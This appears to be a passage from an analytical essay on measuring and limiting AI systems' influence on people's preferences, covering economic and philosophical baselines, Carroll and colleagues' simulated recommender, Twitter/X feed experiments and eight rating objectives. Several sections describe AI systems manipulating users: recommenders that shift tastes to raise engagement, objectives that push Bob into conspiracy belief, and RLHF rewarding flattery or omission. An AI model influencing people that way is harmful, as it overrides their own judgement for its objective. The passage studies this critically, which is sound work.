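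Their proof is a real success for the technical side, because it shows that an AI has nothing to gain from manipulating people under any default, even a questionable one, provided that the predicted values don't depend on what the AI does now. But the baseline still affects what else the AI does. Suppose a language app has to prepare June's lessons in January. If the designer uses the pupil's January interests as the baseline, the pupil would rate poetry at 3 and business letters at 5, so the app prepares business letters. If the designer instead predicts how a good teacher would have developed the pupil's interests, the pupil would rate poetry at 7, so the app prepares poetry. The two versions would give the pupil different educations, even though neither gains by changing her interests.

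Measurement is also difficult. The designer needs to know how the pupil would respond to one course if her interests had developed as they would have under another, and no experiment can put her in that position. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, although a simulator can.

A system with no incentive to change a person can still change him. Suppose the articles a user finds most interesting also radicalise him. A feed with a path-specific objective would still show them, because they interest him now. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. It was not stable in their simulated recommender, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations shifted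 their preferences somewhat. In the radicalisation example, the feed has no incentive to change the user in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because it gains nothing from the change, but it does have one in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense if all of its best policies change him.

Someone also has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this "a complicated ethical decision". Their simulation protected users' preferences but let the system build users' loyalty to the platform, on the assumption that it is acceptable for a firm to win loyalty by giving good service. A critic of social media might have protected loyalty too.

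### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Long before recommender systems, economists argued over whether a want counts for less if it was created by whatever satisfies it. The case for producing more goods is that people want them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his 1958 book *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith asks readers to imagine a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. He is right to look for these things, however odd his wants are. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and satisfying them only stirs them up, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith thinks that modern production also creates the wants it satisfies, and that this weakens the case for producing more.

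Galbraith's condition is procedural. He accepts that satisfying bizarre, frivolous or even immoral wants can be worthwhile, and objects only when the process of satisfying wants also creates them. His baseline is what the person would have wanted without the producer. By that standard, clicks can't justify a feed if they come from a want the feed created.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepts that most wants come from other people but denies that this makes those wants less important. He thinks that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, yet that is no argument against literature. Hayek also argues that a producer can influence wants but not determine them, because each producer is one influence among many and customers still choose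 between competing offers.

Hayek's example shows that Galbraith's baseline excludes too much. A pupil who comes to love algebra would never have wanted it without a teacher, but the teacher still deserves credit. Hayek's point about competition is less reassuring when one system chooses most of what a person reads and adjusts it to her responses, because that system comes closer to determining her wants than a shirt manufacturer could.

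Galbraith still has a point about evidence. If a producer gives someone a craving that makes her miserable and then sells her the cure, her satisfaction with the cure doesn't show that she has gained anything. A love of novels is different, because a life with that want and the means to satisfy it seems better than a life without either. Both wants come from a producer, so their origin can't explain the difference. We have to compare life with each want to life without it, using either the ratings of one of the person's selves or a standard of our own.

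### Nozick on what to expect

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" raises the same problem in distinguishing threats from offers. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would leave him better off. "Expected" can mean what people predict will happen or what morality requires.

Nozick describes a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. Here the moral baseline seems the right one. But Nozick also considers a drug dealer who tells an addict, a regular customer, that he will sell to him today only if the addict beats someone up. Morality may require the dealer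 not to sell at all, and by that standard the addict loses nothing by refusing. Yet the proposal seems to be a threat, because the addict could have predicted a sale on the usual terms. Nozick tentatively suggests that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers.

The suggestion works for the slave, who clearly prefers not to be beaten. It is less useful for an AI that changes what people prefer. Suppose a company has made a lonely user dependent on its chatbot and then announces that it will end their nightly conversations unless she pays. She could have predicted that the conversations would continue, but perhaps morality required the company never to make her dependent. Today she prefers that they continue, but a year ago she might have preferred never to start. To apply Nozick's rule, we would have to decide which preference counts.

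His cases also show that neither kind of baseline is always right. If a designer always predicts what would have happened, the slave's beatings count as normal, and if she always asks what should have happened, she needs a moral theory before she can measure anything.

### Whether a descriptive baseline can carry moral weight

A purely descriptive baseline works well for measurement. A clinical trial can compare a new drug with a placebo or with the best existing drug. The results will differ, and both will be correct, because they answer different questions. Likewise, each row of Leila's table answers a factual question. A designer could publish all five rows and leave readers to draw their own conclusions.

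Using one row to limit the AI raises a moral question, because she then needs a reason to care about departures from that particular course. One possible reason is caution. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) admit that they don't know which changes in preferences are good, but they think that staying close to changes we trust shouldn't turn out too badly. This requires only the judgement that the baseline course is tolerable, and people with very different ideas of a good life could often agree on that. They could agree about an adult who would otherwise have read her usual newspaper, though probably not about the gambler.

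Another reason to prefer inaction to the other baselines is that a company should perhaps be responsible only for what its system adds to a person's life, and not for what would have happened anyway. But this depends on a moral distinction between causing harm and allowing it, which philosophers dispute. It also suits some roles better than others, since we blame a doctor who does nothing while a patient deteriorates, and a school expects a tutor it employs to teach.

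The designer could also ask the person which baseline to use, which is the best hope for one that rests on facts alone. Suppose Leila would want the researchers to compare the assistant with a librarian whether her support for the charge stood at 50, 58 or 64. Then facts about her preferences settle the baseline, and the designer doesn't have to impose one. Researchers could test this by asking people with different opinions which comparison they consider fair. People learning the piano would probably agree on a good piano teacher as the baseline. With political news, the choice may depend on the opinion in dispute. At 64, Leila might trust her newspaper and want it as the baseline, while at 50 she might see its campaign as the influence the assistant should protect her from.

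## Measuring influence against a baseline in simulations and on live platforms

Once a designer has picked a baseline, she has to measure how far her system moves people away from it. Researchers have tried this with simulated users, whose preferences they can inspect, and on social media platforms, where they can compare an algorithm's feed with a chronological one.

### A simulated recommender

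In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tried to measure a recommender system's influence before its release. Companies usually judge a recommender by engagement, meaning how much people click, watch or reply. A recommender that replaced all of a user's tastes would score well as long as she stayed engaged. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises engagement over a long period can increase it by steering people towards those tastes.

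The researchers simulated users because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check an estimate. Each user's taste and each item of content is a direction on a circle, from 0° to 360°. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. At each step the user sees a selection of items and picks one by a version of the Boltzmann rule, so she usually but not always picks something she values.

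Her taste then shifts by a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. She drifts towards tastes she expects the feed to satisfy, and she expects future feeds to resemble whatever is most common in the current one. All users started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices more predictable around 80° and much more predictable around 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement from people whose tastes had settled there.

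A real company wouldn't know these rules, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sessions of ten steps each. Its only data were the selections and the users' choices, which a platform would have. At each step the network estimated the user's taste, and an assumed formula turned that estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training the network to make better predictions therefore also improved its estimates of taste, even though it was never given the users' true tastes. The estimates were nearly as good as those of a method that used the true rules, and they stayed fairly accurate when the assumed formula was somewhat wrong.

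The network could also predict how users would change under a recommender that had not produced its training data, including one that shows random content. That was a fairly easy test, because half of the training sessions came from a recommender that showed random content 80% of the time.

### The distance formula

The researchers used the network to compare a recommender's effects with "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that they were willing to trust. They used two of the baselines described above: the user's initial tastes, and the "natural" tastes she would have developed with random recommendations. Their formula for the distance from a safe course is

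D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item she picked at step *t*, uₜ is her taste then, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the taste she would have had on the safe course. The formula adds up how much more she values each pick than she would have valued it on the safe course.

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's taste from 130° to 270° and shows her items at 270°. She values each item at 1. With her initial taste she would have valued it at cos 140°, or −0.77, so each step adds 1.77 to the distance. If random recommendations would have taken her taste to 80°, then with that natural taste she would value each item at −0.98, and each step adds 1.98.

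The 2022 formula can miss a change in taste because it measures whether a user would have been as happy with the items she was shown if the feed had not changed her preferences. If a feed moves her preference from 130° to 150° while showing her items at 140°, she would value the items equally with either preference, so the distance is zero. The 2024 definition of influence compares the preferences themselves, so it counts this change as influence.

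Carroll and colleagues then trained several recommenders. A short-sighted one maximised the value of the user's next pick. A second used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, to maximise total engagement over the whole session. A third also used reinforcement learning but paid a penalty for distance from both safe courses. If E is engagement, I is the value of the same picks by initial tastes and N is their value by natural tastes, the penalised objective is

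E − ν(E − I) − ν(E − N) = (1 − 2ν)E + νI + νN

The researchers set ν to one third, so that the three quantities count equally, and scored each recommender by the sum of the three.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

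Plain reinforcement learning scored 35% worse on the sum than the short-sighted recommender, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The sums differ slightly from the totals of the columns because of rounding. Plain reinforcement learning got the most engagement by pushing users into one region of the circle, far from where they began. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

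The penalised recommender comes first partly because the researchers trained it on the same sum they used to judge it. But the ranking doesn't depend much on the equal weights. If the two middle columns each count *w* times as much as engagement, the penalised recommender comes first whenever *w* is more than about a fifth. Someone who cares only about engagement would set *w* to 0 and prefer plain reinforcement learning.

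These scores assume perfect knowledge of the simulated users. When the researchers used the trained network for both training and scoring, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the network gave the unpenalised one 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. A company that relied on such a model would have picked the right recommender but underestimated how bad the other was.

### What the penalty costs

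Carroll and colleagues concede that their method penalises some harmless and even good changes, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. For example, if a feed teaches someone to love opera, and neither her initial self nor her natural self would have enjoyed it, the formula counts her new pleasure as a departure. They accept this for the sake of caution. But a strong penalty for leaving the initial tastes would produce a recommender that tries to keep people's tastes fixed, which they don't want either. They combine several measures because they are uncertain what a change is worth, and they insist only that its value shouldn't automatically be zero.

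The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% compared with plain reinforcement learning, and by 8% compared with the short-sighted recommender. The researchers call the loss slight. A company might disagree, and so might users if their engagement reflects real enjoyment.

The researchers admit that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The simulation shows that the method can detect manipulation, but not how common manipulation is. Random content tends to lead users toward 80° because of the rules that the researchers wrote, so the simulation also can't show that a person is better off there than at 270°.

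### What ranking adds to a feed

On live platforms, the usual baseline is a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person follows. When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

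They measured the *amplification* of a set of tweets. If 10% of chronological users and 15% of the comparison sample see at least one tweet from a party, the party's amplification is 50%. An amplification of 0% means that the algorithm does not change how many people the party reaches. The researchers took tweets from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. The algorithm amplified all the major parties, some by more than 200%. In six of the countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and the UK (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The difference in Germany was not significant.

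When the researchers looked at individual politicians, they found no association between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, and every politician might reach 100 people on chronological feeds, with no overlap, and 200 on ranked feeds. Each politician's amplification is then 100%. If the ranked audiences of one party's politicians are the same 200 people, the party still reaches 200 people, and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach different people, it reaches 400, and its amplification is 100%. So even after researchers agree on a baseline, they can get different answers depending on whether they compare parties or individual politicians.

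Exposure is only a first step towards influence on preferences. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the top ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US Twitter users, mixed them together, and asked each user how every tweet affected them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) reports the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers typically vary.

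Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17 SD). Users wanted to see tweets like the ranked ones slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but less when the tweets were political (−0.18 SD). These are reactions to single tweets just after reading them, so they don't show whether anyone's views changed for longer than a few minutes. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general.

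### Switching the algorithm off and on

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of content, but over three months the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

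*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023 that tested whether turning the feed algorithm on or off influences users' politics. The researchers recruited active US users through a polling firm, and 4,965 completed the study. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had always or mostly done so.

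Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. The researchers compared each group with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
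| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on except the last was statistically significant, but these effects were modest. None of the effects of switching it off was statistically significant. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. In the raw answers, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

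A small sample can't explain why switching off had no effect, because that half of the experiment had three times as many participants. If switching off had reversed the 0.12 SD shift, the researchers would very probably have detected it. Their result matches that of the Facebook and Instagram study, and it suggests how that study could have found no effect even if the algorithms had changed people's views earlier.

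### Why switching off need not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues traced the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists (0.18 SD), whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Among the minority of participants who let the researchers record their feeds, switching the algorithm on increased the share of conservative posts in the chronological feed by nine percentage points, or 60%, which implies a rise from about 15% to about 24%. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

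This can mislead a researcher. Suppose a user's support for a policy would be 40 out of 100 if she had never used the algorithm, and using it raised her support to 50. She then switches to a chronological feed full of accounts she found through the algorithm, and her support stays at 50. A researcher studying people who switch the algorithm off would compare 50 with 50 and find no influence, while one studying people who switch it on would compare 50 with 40 and find ten points of influence.

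As with the companion chatbot, the result depends on when the comparison starts, and starting when the system is switched on comes closer to showing what would have happened without it. This difference doesn't show up in the Bob example, because Bob recovers at once. Real people keep the accounts they followed, the arguments they remember and the friends they made. That alone doesn't make the influence bad, since the effects of good teaching last too.

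The asymmetry might also come from differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it is X's default, so the experiment may understate the effect of first encountering it.

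The same problem affects other studies that use chronological feeds. Milli and colleagues point out that the algorithm influences whom users follow, and therefore what their chronological feeds contain. It may also influence what people write, if they learn to post what the algorithm rewards. Huszár and colleagues note that their chronological users saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter also used the results to improve its ranking, so the experiment changed the algorithm it was measuring.

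Technical methods can give a closer estimate of how a person would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues trained a second model to infer a user's initial tastes from her later choices, and a third to simulate how those tastes would have developed under a different recommender from the start. On simulated users this was generally less accurate than predicting forwards, and it can go back only as far as the platform's records. Another option is to remove the platform entirely. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018, while switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not, because people who leave also lose the accounts they follow.

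### Whether the reference is the right one

Better experiments can settle how large a difference is, which way it goes and how long it lasts, but they can't show that people ought to end up close to the reference feed. The Facebook and Instagram study gives a good reason to doubt that they should. Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds showed people more untrustworthy content on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. If the chronological feed defines the uninfluenced course, the algorithms influenced people partly by showing them fewer untrustworthy posts. A limit on departures from that course would push the platforms to show more of them.

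Milli and colleagues also tested a baseline built from users' stated wishes, a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the ranked one, which seems to support using stated wishes as the baseline. But the reduction came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers warn that a platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, and that users might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were more of them.

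Twitter's algorithm showed people more of their opponents' tweets than they would have seen in the feed they asked for. A designer who thinks people should decide what they read would count this as a fault, while one who thinks citizens need to hear from the other side, even when they would rather not, might count it as a benefit.

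## Choosing whose ratings count: eight objectives compared

A designer who can measure her system's influence still has to decide what the system should maximise. If the system changes a person, she has to choose which version of that person does the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that choice.

### The eight formulas

Below, r(θ, t) is short for the rating written earlier as R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which a person in preference state θ gives to what happens at step *t*. The person starts in state θ₀, is in θₜ at step *t*, and ends in θ_H after H steps. For every objective but the last, the AI looks for the policy that maximizes the formula's expected value.

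1. Real-time: Σₜ r(θₜ, t). The person rates each step as she is at that moment.
2. Final: Σₜ r(θ_H, t). She rates every step in hindsight, as she is at the end.
3. Initial: Σₜ r(θ₀, t). She rates every step as she was at the start.
4. Natural shifts: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) r(θ, t). The self she would have been by step *t*, had the AI done nothing, rates that step.
5. Constrained real-time: Σₜ r(θₜ, t), but only among policies with P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop), which leave her preferences to develop as they would have under inaction.
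6. Myopic: r(θₜ, t), for the current step alone.
7. Privileged: Σₜ r(θ*, t). One self that the designer has picked, θ*, rates everything.
8. Unambiguous desirability: the expected value of Σₜ r(θ, t) must be at least as high as under inaction for every reachable θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI takes one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

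### Bob over three steps

As before, natural Bob rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at 10, while influenced Bob rates exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. Suppose a session lasts three steps and Bob starts in his natural state.

If the AI exposes him every time, he is natural at the first step and influenced at the other two. His real-time ratings are −100, 100 and 100, which add up to 100. He ends the session influenced, so in hindsight he rates all three exposures 100, for a total of 300. His initial self rates each of them −100, for a total of −300. If the AI never exposes him, he stays natural throughout and the total is 30 by all three methods.

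| Objective | Never expose | Always expose | What the AI does | If Bob starts influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 | Always exposes | Always exposes |
| Final | 30 | 300 | Always exposes | Always exposes |
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Never exposes | Always exposes |
| Natural shifts | 30 | −300 | Never exposes | Exposes once, then stops |
| Constrained real-time | 30 | Ruled out | Never exposes | Never exposes |
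| Myopic (first step) | 10 | −100 | Never exposes | Always exposes |
| Privileged, natural Bob | 30 | −300 | Never exposes | Never exposes |
| Privileged, influenced Bob | −300 | 300 | Always exposes | Always exposes |
| Unambiguous desirability | Passes | Fails: natural Bob gives −300, not 30 | Never exposes | Never exposes |

The AI could also mix the two actions, but when Bob starts out natural, no mixed sequence beats the better of the two in the table.

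The last column is included because some objectives protect Bob only if he happens to arrive uninfluenced. If he arrives as a conspiracy theorist, the initial and myopic objectives prevent the recovery that inaction would bring, because they use the ratings of a Bob who wants more exposure. Under the natural-shifts objective, influenced Bob rates the first step and natural Bob rates the other two. The highest-scoring course is therefore one exposure followed by inaction, which delays his recovery by a step and scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

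Session length also affects which policy scores higher in real-time ratings. Over H steps, constant exposure scores 100H − 200 and inaction scores 10H, so exposure scores higher from three steps onwards. By final ratings, exposure scores higher even in a one-step session, by 100 to 10.

### Rating at the time and in hindsight

Real-time ratings are appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's taste at the time. But as with the simulated recommender, the AI also scores higher by moving people into states in which they give higher ratings.

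For real-time ratings, Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that covers cases with two preference states, predictable transitions and no way back from the influenced state. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the influence than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy influences her when the session is long enough. Suppose she would rate each step at 10 if left alone and at 11 after being influenced. However low she rates the change itself, the extra point per step eventually outweighs that rating.

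Under real-time ratings, natural Bob rates only the first exposure, and influenced Bob rates all the rest. To stop the AI, natural Bob would have to rate exposure below −170 in a three-step session and below −800 in a ten-step one. A defender of real-time ratings can reply that natural Bob would have rated exposure lower if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so terrible, but a rating that has to fall as the session gets longer no longer measures how bad exposure is. Carroll and colleagues add that influenced Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and the contest would never end.

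Maximizing real-time ratings can even lead an AI to act against a preference that a person holds both before and after being influenced. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. Over three steps, though, the AI earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by influencing her twice and then stopping, compared with 15 for leaving her alone throughout. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect the preference that both selves share. An argument for influencing her is that, if ratings from different selves are comparable, she is 20 points better off in the influenced state whichever action the AI takes. If the change were relief from depression, many people would want the AI to bring it about.

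Using final ratings assumes that people's judgement improves with experience. This is often true, but the AI can influence the people who will later do the judging. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its answers. People compare answers after reading them, so an answer scores well if it wins the reader over, even by flattery, false authority or leaving something out. The analogy holds only if we treat the reader's state as changing word by word. If a whole answer counts as one step, RLHF looks more like the myopic objective, since the training usually rewards only the next answer.

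### Derek, who would hate being a poet

The initial ratings objective fixes in advance whose ratings count, so the AI can't gain by changing the judge. But it may hold the person to preferences she would otherwise have outgrown, which is called lock-in. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the outset, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he was bound to question them later. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because by then he may express the same ones.

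One example shows both lock-in and the opposite fault. In a cooperative cooking game, a robot and a human make soup, and each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The human comes to enjoy whichever job she does. If she likes carrying onions, she has three enjoyable deliveries per soup, but if she likes only plates, she has one. Suppose she starts out liking only plates. A robot that maximises real-time ratings gains by blocking the plates until she takes up onions. A robot that maximises initial ratings gains by keeping her away from the onions, even when carrying one would help the team, because she might discover that she likes carrying them.

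Keeping the judge fixed doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave the person as he is. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Their character, Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never starts. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate the life.

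In their version, the unhappy poet rates each step of his new life at −10. To complete the arithmetic, suppose that ambitious Derek rates each step as a poet at 10, and that both selves rate any other step at 0. If the AI encourages Derek for ten steps, he spends the first getting started and the other nine writing. By his initial ratings this is worth 90, and leaving him alone is worth 0, so an AI that uses those ratings encourages him at every step. By the ratings he holds at each step, the same encouragement is worth −90.

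Natural shifts was meant to improve on initial ratings by allowing for the ways people would have changed anyway, but it does not protect Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept dreaming of poetry, so ambitious Derek still rates every step. The same happens with the reader who enjoys clickbait until it disillusions her. If she had read ordinary news, she would never have become disillusioned, so both objectives have the feed serve her clickbait throughout.

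The AI gains nothing from the change in the person in either case. Derek's misery is a side effect of giving his earlier self what he asked for. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method, which Carroll and colleagues consider related to natural shifts, has the same limit.

If only Derek's final ratings count, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop. Presumably he then drops poetry and recovers his ambition, so he looks back on his years as a poet with approval.

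The assistant may not wrong Derek by getting him started. He wanted to be a poet knowing that it might not make him happy, and plenty of people would choose a calling over contentment. Carroll and colleagues object to leading someone into constant unhappiness only to satisfy a goal he no longer has. That objection is strongest against the later steps, when the assistant keeps encouraging him after he wants to stop.

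### Shorter sight, no influence, or one chosen self

Three of the objectives deal with influence more bluntly. A myopic AI ignores the future, so it can't plan to change anyone for the sake of later ratings. This protects natural Bob, who has to dislike the first exposure before he can enjoy the second, but not the clickbait reader, who enjoys the first piece straight away. A more far-sighted system would account for her later loss of interest, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets the system find slower ways to influence people, such as building a habit, so no horizon prevents both problems.

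A system that looks short-sighted can also end up optimising over a longer period. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking the one it predicts will keep the user watching longest in that session, and its engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the latest sessions and release it again. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle amounts to a standard method of reinforcement learning, and that with accurate enough predictions it converges on the policy that maximises watching time over the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate and real users keep changing, so how far this happens in practice is unknown.

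The constrained real-time ratings objective forbids influence. In the five examples that Carroll and colleagues apply to every objective, the AI therefore always takes its default action, which is to do nothing or, for the clickbait reader, to show ordinary news.

The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right self, but the formula doesn't help her choose. The feed leaves Bob alone if θ* is natural Bob and influences him if θ* is influenced Bob. The favoured self also doesn't always survive, since Derek ends up an unhappy poet when θ* is ambitious Derek.

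### Asking every possible self

Unambiguous desirability requires that no self be worse off, by its own ratings, than if the system had never existed. It looks the most neutral of the eight objectives because the designer doesn't have to choose whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if nobody would do better by staying out.

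It also extends a test for nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that steer people towards one of them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that manipulation can produce that favourable judgement, and proposed that she should approve both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues' rule applies to long series of actions, and it takes into account the selves she could have become as well as those she does become.

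The rule never compares one self's numbers with another's. If influenced Bob multiplied all his ratings by a thousand, the answer would be the same, whereas under natural Bob's own real-time objective a few large numbers from influenced Bob can settle everything. Nor does the rule always forbid influence. In one example Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Suppose these are the ratings:

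| Who is rating | Taylor stays stuck | Taylor becomes a cook | Taylor becomes a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor the cook | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Taylor the teacher | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Everyone agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor towards either career. The rule permits useful help even though the two later selves disagree about which career is best.

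This objective doesn't settle which career to choose, however. Both careers satisfy it, and neither is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues let the AI break such ties arbitrarily, though they suggest that later work could look for a rule that shares the gains fairly among the selves. The choice here decides what someone does for a living, and a company with a stake in a catering college could break every tie in favour of cooking and still satisfy the objective.

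#### A veto for selves that only manipulation would produce

Every reachable self has a veto, including selves that the AI will never bring about. Suppose Bob's feed gains a third action, showing him accurate articles about how conspiracy theories spread, which leaves him in his natural state. Natural Bob rates the articles at 15 a step, compared with 10 for inaction. Influenced Bob finds them insulting and rates them at −150, compared with −100 for inaction. Over three steps, the articles would raise natural Bob's total by 15 points but lower influenced Bob's from −300 to −450, so the rule forbids them.

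Influenced Bob doesn't exist in this story, and would exist only if the feed did what natural Bob most wants it not to do. If engineers removed the feed's ability to show conspiracy theories, influenced Bob would be unreachable and the objective would allow the articles. The objective can therefore forbid an AI from helping people because the AI has gained a new way to manipulate them, even one it never uses.

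A defender might propose to consult only the selves that the person actually becomes. But the AI can influence which selves those are, so it could choose whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues describe a related fault in earlier work on groups whose preferences change, where the best policy may begin with actions that everybody dislikes because they lead to agreement later. The designer could instead exclude selves that result from manipulation, but she would then need to judge what counts as manipulation, which the rule was meant to avoid.

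Unlikely selves can also veto an action. Suppose piano lessons have one chance in a thousand of producing a pupil who detests the piano and would rather never have started. That self rates the lessons below inaction, so the rule forbids them, even though in the other 999 cases the pupil is glad to have learned. The designer could ignore selves below some probability, but the ratings don't determine what that probability should be.

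The veto also ensures that the AI never follows a policy that the person's initial self would rate below inaction, because that self is always reachable. None of the objectives that rely on later ratings ensures this.

#### Agreement that doesn't protect the person

Unanimity can also allow influence that looks bad. Charlie's assistant can frighten him into drinking two units of water a day instead of one. Calm Charlie prefers two units to one, and so do the more frightened versions of him who aim for three or four. All his reachable selves therefore prefer this policy over the assistant doing nothing, so it meets the unanimity requirement. Yet Charlie's rating at each moment falls from −1 to −5 because he is now anxious.

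The rule misses this because each self compares the two policies using only his own ratings. Frightened Charlie's anxiety lowers both of his ratings by the same amount, so it cancels out. To register that Charlie has become more anxious, an objective would have to compare calm Charlie's ratings with frightened Charlie's. Real-time ratings allow that comparison, and under them the assistant leaves him alone. Because the rule never compares ratings between selves, it avoids disputes about scale, but it also misses changes that make the person worse off in every situation. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

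Selves can also agree by mistake, because θ includes beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example from politics in which a unanimity principle favours a reform, although the status quo does better on any set of beliefs that one might adopt for society as a whole. The same can happen within one person. Suppose an assistant can help Mia move to a town that is either a theatre centre or a mountain resort. One possible Mia loves theatre and thinks it 80% likely that the town is a theatre centre. Another loves climbing and thinks it 80% likely that the town is a resort. Each would rate the move at 4 if the town is what she hoped for and −6 if it isn't, so each expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. Both prefer moving to staying, which they rate at 0.

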